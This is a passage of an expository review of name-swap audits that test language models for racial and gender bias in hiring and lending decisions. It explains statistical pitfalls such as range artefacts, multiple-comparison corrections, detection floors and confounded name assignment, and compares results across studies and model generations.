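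### Comparing six groups at once

Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to compare such gaps with the model's own noise. They wrote 24 short profiles for hiring, 12 for lending and 12 for medical triage, none of which indicated race, sex or age. They presented each profile under six names, one each for White, Black and Hispanic men and women, chosen from five names per group. For hiring, the model decided whether to advance the candidate and gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the instructions, such as asking for a direct decision or a simulated debate between two reviewers, and sent each request at least twice. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B.

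In an earlier draft, they had taken the range of scores across the six names and divided it by the difference between two runs of the same request. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as substantial bias. But the range of six numbers is usually wider than the difference between two, whatever the numbers measure. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 1.128σ for two draws and 2.534σ for six, so

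ratio expected with no bias = 2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

This artefact accounted for almost all of the apparent bias. The same error affects yes-or-no decisions. If a model approves 10% of applicants at random, two answers differ 18% of the time, but six answers are not all the same 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

To correct the error, Morla and colleagues divided the range across six names by the range they would expect from six repeated requests. They had 34 combinations of model, field and instructions. In the 23 where they could estimate the noise reasonably well, the median ratio was 0.88, so scores typically varied no more between names than between runs. Only two ratios were clearly above 1, both for Llama, and the same groups did not consistently score higher in either case.

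A range within one profile is too noisy to reveal a small but consistent preference, so they also ran a randomisation test. They averaged each group's scores over all profiles and measured the difference between the highest and lowest averages. Then they shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference at least as large. After they corrected for the number of tests, four combinations remained significant, all in hiring: two for Claude Sonnet and one each for Claude Fable and Llama.

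White men's names had the lowest average score in all four. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, Claude Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 applications with White men's names (50%) and 31 of 48 with Black women's names (65%).

I think the names are the main reason for doubt. If individual names shifted scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest and lowest group averages among six groups of five names would typically differ by about 2.3 points, even if race and sex had no effect. White men's names came last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 that the researchers added later, but both sets used the same names, so a quirk of the five white men's names would have repeated.

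Morla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of individual names from the effects of groups. They did check whether one surname affected the results, because volunteers found Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest of the 30 names to pronounce. After they dropped both names with that surname, White men's names scored lowest in three of the four combinations. When Claude Haiku reasoned before answering, however, Black men's names scored lowest. The groups differed by 4.5 points in that case, the widest difference in the study, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = .087).

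### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests many groups, models and jobs will find some gaps by luck. With 36 independent tests at the 5% threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial gaps, so each p-value had to be below 0.05/14, or .0036. Two models with p-values of .019 and .041 no longer passed. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

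p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank / m

That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of them should be false positives.

None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 comparisons survived this correction. In lending, for example, models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale. The interval of 0.016 to 0.074 implies a p-value of about .002, but the correction requires the smallest of 36 p-values to be below .0014. A real effect can fail this test. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their data would also fit a small ratings advantage for Black applicants, since the advantage in hiring was almost the same size as in lending.

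The outcome also depends on which tests the auditor groups together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Morla and colleagues changed their list of tests after realising that it counted some overlapping data twice. Four results remained significant with the new list. Six would have done so with the original list, and three with a stricter correction. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by naming one main test before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

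### Making a null result informative

An audit that finds no significant gap may have tested a fair model, or may have been too small to detect an unfair one. The auditor can distinguish these by reporting the detection floor, the smallest effect the audit would usually detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% threshold,

detection floor ≈ 2.8 × standard error

Vohra and Ravikiran's first set of disguised hiring rankings had a standard error of 0.090 positions, which put the floor at 0.25. They wanted to know whether models penalised Black applicants by as much as 0.067 positions, the largest racial penalty that *FairFund-Bench* had found in rankings. Their audit would usually have missed an effect that small, so they collected an additional set of rankings four times as large as the first. This reduced the standard error to 0.027 and the floor to 0.074.

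They then ran an equivalence test, which presumes that the effect is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance. The auditor concludes that the effect is smaller only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin on either side of zero. The difference between Black and White applicants was 0.008 positions, and the far end of its interval was 0.052, inside the margin of 0.067. The lending and triage rankings were less precise, with floors of 0.132 and 0.232.

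One possible objection to the hiring result is that Vohra and Ravikiran decided to collect more data after seeing their first estimate, which they disclose. But the added rankings alone give a 90% interval that reaches only about 0.055, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the data they had already seen. Another is that the calculation clusters by ranking rather than by name. By my estimate, the effects of individual names would need a standard deviation of about 0.05 positions to overturn the result, far more than they found.

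An effect can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. The slight advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings was barely significant before correction for multiple tests, but an equivalence test showed that it was smaller than the 0.090 points found in *FairFund-Bench*.

Auditors can also test their methods by planting a disparity of known size and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their triage rankings:

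| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates are close to the planted values, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. The method reliably detected disparities of 0.25 or more, well above the size in dispute. Morla and colleagues planted a much larger disparity, a penalty of 25 points out of 100 for Black women's names. Their software recovered it, which shows that the software works but not that it could detect a gap of 2 points.

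A planted disparity tests the analysis but does not show whether the model registered the names. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, used a different control, which confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality but also did not show whether they registered the names.

### A precise estimate of the wrong thing

None of these methods will help if the two groups have different resumes. Vohra and Ravikiran ran into this problem when they tested whether rewording their instructions changed the results. Under one new wording, models rated Black applicants 0.32 standard deviations below White ones, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.42. The original wording had shown no such penalty, so the new wording seemed to have created a large bias.

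The applications that carried Black names in this test were weaker than those that carried White names. Under the original wording, they had averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for the others. In the main experiment, where every application appeared under every name, the averages for Black and White names were both 3.18.

The imbalance came from the way the researchers had assigned names to the 12 applications. For example, suppose an auditor pairs applications from a list of 12 with names from a list of 40, in order, restarting each list when it runs out. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, the first application gets only the first name, the fifth, the ninth and so on. If the list of names repeats the same four races in order, that application always gets a name associated with the same race.

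When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06. They also reran the test with each application assigned equally often to every group and found an effect of 0.01. More requests under the faulty assignment would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. An auditor who tests a subset of the resumes can catch this error by comparing the average baseline score of the resumes assigned to each group.

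## What name-swap audits of language models have found

Some published name-swap audits found that language models favoured applicants with White names, others found that they favoured applicants with Black names, and a few found no gap. The audits used different names, resumes and prompts, so the number of results on each side is weak evidence of which applicants the models favour.

### Early audits

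Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, took 334 real resumes from information technology, teaching and construction. They gave each resume four names from the Boston and Chicago list, one for each combination of race and sex. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and an early version of Anthropic's Claude then judged, "yes" or "no", whether each resume suited a job category. Among resumes that did suit the category, no model approved those with names of one race or sex significantly more often than those with names of the other.

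Every resume appeared under all four names, so Gao and colleagues are mistaken to discount this result on the ground that the resumes differed between candidates in education and experience. The audit's real weakness is that the task was easy. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard were right about 94% of the time, so few resumes were close enough to the threshold for a name to change the decision. Veldanda and colleagues also used a statistical test that ignores the matching. With 240 resumes per race in the largest category and a pass rate of 90%, such a test would usually miss a gap smaller than about 8 percentage points. The audit could still detect large effects, such as Claude's much lower approval rate for women who mentioned a pregnancy or a maternity break.

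Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, audited three embedding models built on Mistral 7B (E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral). Embedding models turn a text into a vector instead of writing an answer. They put names on 554 real resumes and measured how similar each resume was to job descriptions in nine occupations. For every job description, they selected the most similar 10% of resumes and tested whether White and Black names appeared equally often among them. White names appeared significantly more often in 85.1% of the 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation.

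That figure is a share of tests, not a contact gap. Suppose a pool contains 50,000 resumes with White names and 50,000 with Black names, and a model selects 10,000 of them. If 5,100 of those have White names, the selection rates are 10.2% for White names and 9.8% for Black names, a gap of 0.4 points that is just large enough to be statistically significant. If 6,000 have White names, the gap is 4 points. Either result counts as one test in favour of White names, so a model with a gap of 0.4 points in every occupation would favour White names in 100% of tests.

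The result also depends on which White names the researchers used. The United States has about 5.5 times as many White people as Black people, so Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they repeated the tests with White names that were about as frequent as the Black names, Black names came out ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

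Name frequency probably explains the reversal, but the second set also used different names, such as Virginia and Wilbert instead of May and John, which may suggest a different age or class. The frequency counts are also rough, because a count of "May" or "Hope" includes many uses that aren't names.

### Real applications to a school district

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested models on real applications for teaching jobs at a large public school district in Texas. They obtained the applications through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a resume and a recorded interview. They changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each application, one for a man and one for a woman of each of four races. They also removed mentions of husbands and wives. They replaced each applicant's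 college with one of three similar Texas universities, because a historically Black college might have contradicted a White name.

Eight models rated the applicants from 1 to 5: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Claude Instant, Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. They tended to rate women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The differences were no larger than about 0.2 standard deviations, and the racial gaps were smaller for Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. When asked directly, the models usually identified the intended race from the name more than 90% of the time.

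Gaebler and colleagues then varied the task for GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The same groups stayed ahead each time. A version of the study published in 2025 covered 11 models and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, found the same pattern, with differences that were often just a few percentage points.

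The names are a weaker part of the design. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict race and sex from a name, then chose the 20 full names for each group that it classified most confidently. These names signal race strongly, but the selection method did not control for differences in social class that they may also signal.

### Opposite directions in one study

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B two tasks, using 40 first names for each combination of four races and two sexes. In the first task, the model picked one person for a job from a list of names with no resumes. When the list contained four women of different races, GPT-3.5 picked the White name most often in 35 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 29. GPT-3.5 picked the Black name most often in only one occupation, and Llama 3 in two.

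In the second task, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 recommended a salary for one person at a time. Given only a name and an occupation, both models offered White men the most in nearly every occupation where the groups differed significantly. The researchers then added 20 biographies for each of 28 occupations and paired each biography with all 320 names. With identical biographies, each model offered Black men more than White men in 16 occupations and less in only one or two. White women, whom both models had picked most often from the lists, received lower offers than White men in 19 occupations from GPT-3.5 and 16 from Llama 3.

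Most of the gaps in Black men's favour were under 2%. The occupation counts may also overstate the evidence, because the analysis accounted for variation between biographies but not between individual names. Still, the names and models were the same throughout, so a change of names can't explain why the direction changed.

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) to write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. Each prompt contained one of 300 first names and, in some versions, a job title and a level of qualification, but no resume. Acceptance rates differed by at most 3.8 percentage points between the six groups in any one model, and Hispanic men often had the lowest rate.

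In their results for Mistral 7B, the gap in acceptance rates between groups depended on how qualified the prompt said the applicants were. The model accepted at least 98% of every group when the prompt described the applicants as highly qualified, and less than 0.4% when it described them as not qualified. When the prompt described them as "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women.

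### Black men and Black women

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes from 0 to 100. They made the resumes by randomly combining work histories, education and skills from 25,000 real resumes for 20 entry-level jobs. They then randomly assigned each one a name that signalled a Black or White man or woman. As in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the groups' resumes were equally good on average but not identical.

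The table compares each group with White men. The last column assumes that an employer advances every applicant who scores at least 80, as about 35% did.

| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of passing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

White men were 1.4 points more likely to pass than Black men, but White women were 0.3 points less likely to pass than Black women. The two gaps average about 0.55 points in favour of White names, which poorly describes how the model treated either sex.

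The scores hardly depended on whether the prompt gave only a job title or a full job posting, but they varied somewhat with the applicant's state. The advantage for women was larger in California and New York than in Florida, Georgia and Texas, and the penalty for Black men appeared smaller. With only five states, it's hard to know whether politics explains these differences, as the researchers suggest, or something else about the states does.

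The 2025 version by An, Huang and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. In their summary for VoxDev, they report that all five models scored women higher and that most scored Black men lower than White men. The standard errors in the earlier version allow for similarities between resumes for the same job, but not between resumes with the same name. A few unusual names could account for much of a score difference as small as 0.3 points out of 100.

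### Fourteen models with the same profiles

Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models. All but one of the models judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman of the same race, in addition to the 24,024 Black-White pairs described earlier. Positive gaps in the table favour White applicants or men, and negative gaps favour Black applicants or women.

| Model | Released | Approved | Race gap in points (95% interval) | Gender gap in points |
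|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
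| GPT-oss 120B | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
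| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

(Approval rates are from the race audit. GPT-oss approved 13% there but 45% in the gender audit, a difference so large that one figure may be an error. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured White names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models.

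They also write that the GPT-3.5 gap exceeds the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' main estimate of the human gap is 2.1 points, so the two gaps are practically equal in percentage points. The model's gap is much smaller in relative terms because the model approved nearly everyone. White names had a relative advantage of about 2% with GPT-3.5 and 9% with human employers.

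That high approval rate probably makes the model's preference look smaller than it is. If the model's underlying judgements follow a bell curve, the same preference would produce a gap of about 5 points at an approval rate of 50%. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to differ from the later models by even more than the table shows, at least with these names and this prompt.

### Did the direction reverse between generations?

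One model can't establish how models from 2023 behaved in general. An, Acquaye and colleagues tested several others from that year, and averaging their results for men and women gives racial gaps in both directions. Across 41 job descriptions, Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama 2 accepted applicants with Black names about 0.5 percentage points more often than those with White names, while the middle-sized Llama 2 accepted applicants with White names about 0.8 points more often. The prompts didn't include resumes, but the results don't suggest that models from 2023 generally favoured White names.

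GPT-3.5 itself produced different results in different audits:

| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Task | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | Match a resume to a job category | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a real application | Minorities ahead | Women ahead |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Pick a name from a list | White names ahead | Women ahead |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Set a salary from a biography | Black men ahead of White men | Men mostly ahead |
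| An, Acquaye and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection | No clear gap between Black and White | Women ahead |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score an invented resume | Black men behind, Black women ahead | Women ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | Approve or reject a profile | White names ahead | Men ahead |

OpenAI released several versions under the name GPT-3.5, which could explain some of these differences. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two resume audits of the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none, so something besides the model must affect the results.

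Later models don't show a clear trend either. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. The three OpenAI models they highlight are consistent with this, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14. Across all 13 models released after 2023, however, the rank correlation between release date and race gap is about −0.14. The newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

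Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign of a common cause. Their published race and gender gaps have a correlation of 0.31 across the 13 models with both results. Without GPT-3.5, the correlation falls to −0.07, so the apparent link depends on that one model.

All 13 later models had negative race gaps. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the results were independent, but they may not be, because every model judged the same profiles under names from the same lists. If newer models share an odd reaction to some of those names, possibly because some are famous from audits, it would push all of their gaps in the same direction.

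### Audits from late 2026

Recent audits have mostly found small gaps or none. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested 400 names on MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Some names signalled race or ethnicity, and others were Indian surnames associated with particular castes. The study held qualifications fixed and measured the models' associations with each name separately from the name's effect on scores and shortlist decisions. It found little or no bias, and the significant differences were concentrated in Nemotron. Gao and colleagues had also found no clear racial gap in GPT-OSS.

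*The Audit Decides the Verdict* also found no significant gaps in the five recent models it tested. When recent audits find a difference, White men sometimes come last, as in AgentFairBench. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (October 2026) suggests that education also matters.

Several of the companies behind these models have since released newer ones, to which the results may not apply.

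### How the audits compare

The table shows the controls in the main audits. The names column counts names for each combination of race and sex.

| Audit | Names | Class control | Token control | Resumes | Format | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | Boston and Chicago list | None | None | 334 real | Yes or no | No clear gap |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 20 | None | Text frequency only | 554 real | Top 10% by similarity | White names, or Black names when equally frequent |
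| Gaebler and colleagues | 20 | Similar colleges | None | 801 real applications | Rating | Women and minorities |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 40 | None | None | None, or 560 biographies | Choice, or salary | White names in choices, Black men over White men in salaries |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | 50 | None | None | None | Written decision | Varied by model |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Distinctive names | None | None | 361,000 invented | Score | Women, with Black men last |
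| Gao and colleagues | About 19 | None | None | 24,024 invented pairs | Yes or no | White names in one model, Black names or no clear gap in 13 |

None of these audits matched names on the social class they suggest. The Texas study used similar colleges, which equalised one sign of class on the resume but not what a model might infer from the name. Wilson and Caliskan came closest to controlling for how names are split into tokens, because they controlled for name frequency and frequent names are more often single tokens. Their result reversed with this control. The other audits' results might also have been different with other names.

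### Why the audits disagree

Many researchers suspect that post-training is the cause. This is the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, partly to make its answers less offensive. Gaebler and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), and Gao and colleagues offer a similar one. If the text a model first learns from favours White men, developers may overcorrect for this in post-training.

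The idea is plausible, but none of these audits tests it. Developers trained the embedding models to match texts rather than to give acceptable answers. These models favoured White names in the main comparison, which fits the idea, but the result with equally frequent names does not. Developers of open-weight models often publish a version from before post-training, so an auditor could test the idea by giving both versions the same resumes and comparing the probability of "yes". Llama 3.1 8B would be a good candidate because it had the largest racial gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

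Models may also have become less biased more generally over time. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had less racial and gender bias, though they still responded to applicants' educational background. Such an improvement would explain smaller gaps, but not why some models favour Black applicants. It also fits poorly with An, Huang and colleagues' finding that most of the five models they tested gave Black men lower scores, since four of the five came out in 2024. Gao and colleagues crossed race with sex in their profiles, so they could have compared Black men with Black women, but they report only the combined racial gap.

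The evidence that the choice of names matters is better, because Wilson and Caliskan changed the names and kept the models, resumes and job descriptions the same. But they tested only embedding models, and their experiment doesn't show whether frequency or another difference between the names caused the reversal. An auditor could rerun the profiles from Gao and colleagues with names matched on frequency, token count and perceived class. If GPT-3.5 still favoured White names and newer models still favoured Black ones, the case for a change between model generations would be much stronger.

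The evidence is mixed on whether an audit's format affects its results. *Fragile preferences* found that GPT-4o mini picked the woman 54.8% of the time in forced choices between a man and a woman. Gao and colleagues found that the same model approved women 1.85 percentage points more often than men when it judged applicants one at a time. Both results favour women, but forced choices can turn a slight preference into many wins. Presentation order mattered much more than gender in the same forced choices, as GPT-4o mini picked the candidate in the position it favoured 92.8% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal between ratings and rankings in newer models, so format alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement among audits.

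The information in the prompt can also change the direction of the gap. In the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, both models offered White men the highest salaries at first, but offered Black men more after the researchers added biographies. Because the format and the names stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence among the older audits that context has an effect.

The wording of the job posting may matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and DeepSeek-R1 on differently worded postings. Postings that stressed assertiveness lowered women's scores, while wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Coded exclusionary language sharply lowered non-White candidates' scores. The study stated candidates' race and gender explicitly, so its effects may be larger than those a name would produce.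 Karvonen and Marks, who used names, also found that a company description could create a racial gap.

But some changes of context had little effect. Gaebler and colleagues got similar results after moving the school district to West Virginia, and so did An, Huang and colleagues after adding full job postings. Both tests used GPT-3.5 with detailed applications. Context may matter most when the model has little other information, as in the salary task without biographies. This could also apply to the audit by Gao and colleagues, which left out the job descriptions.
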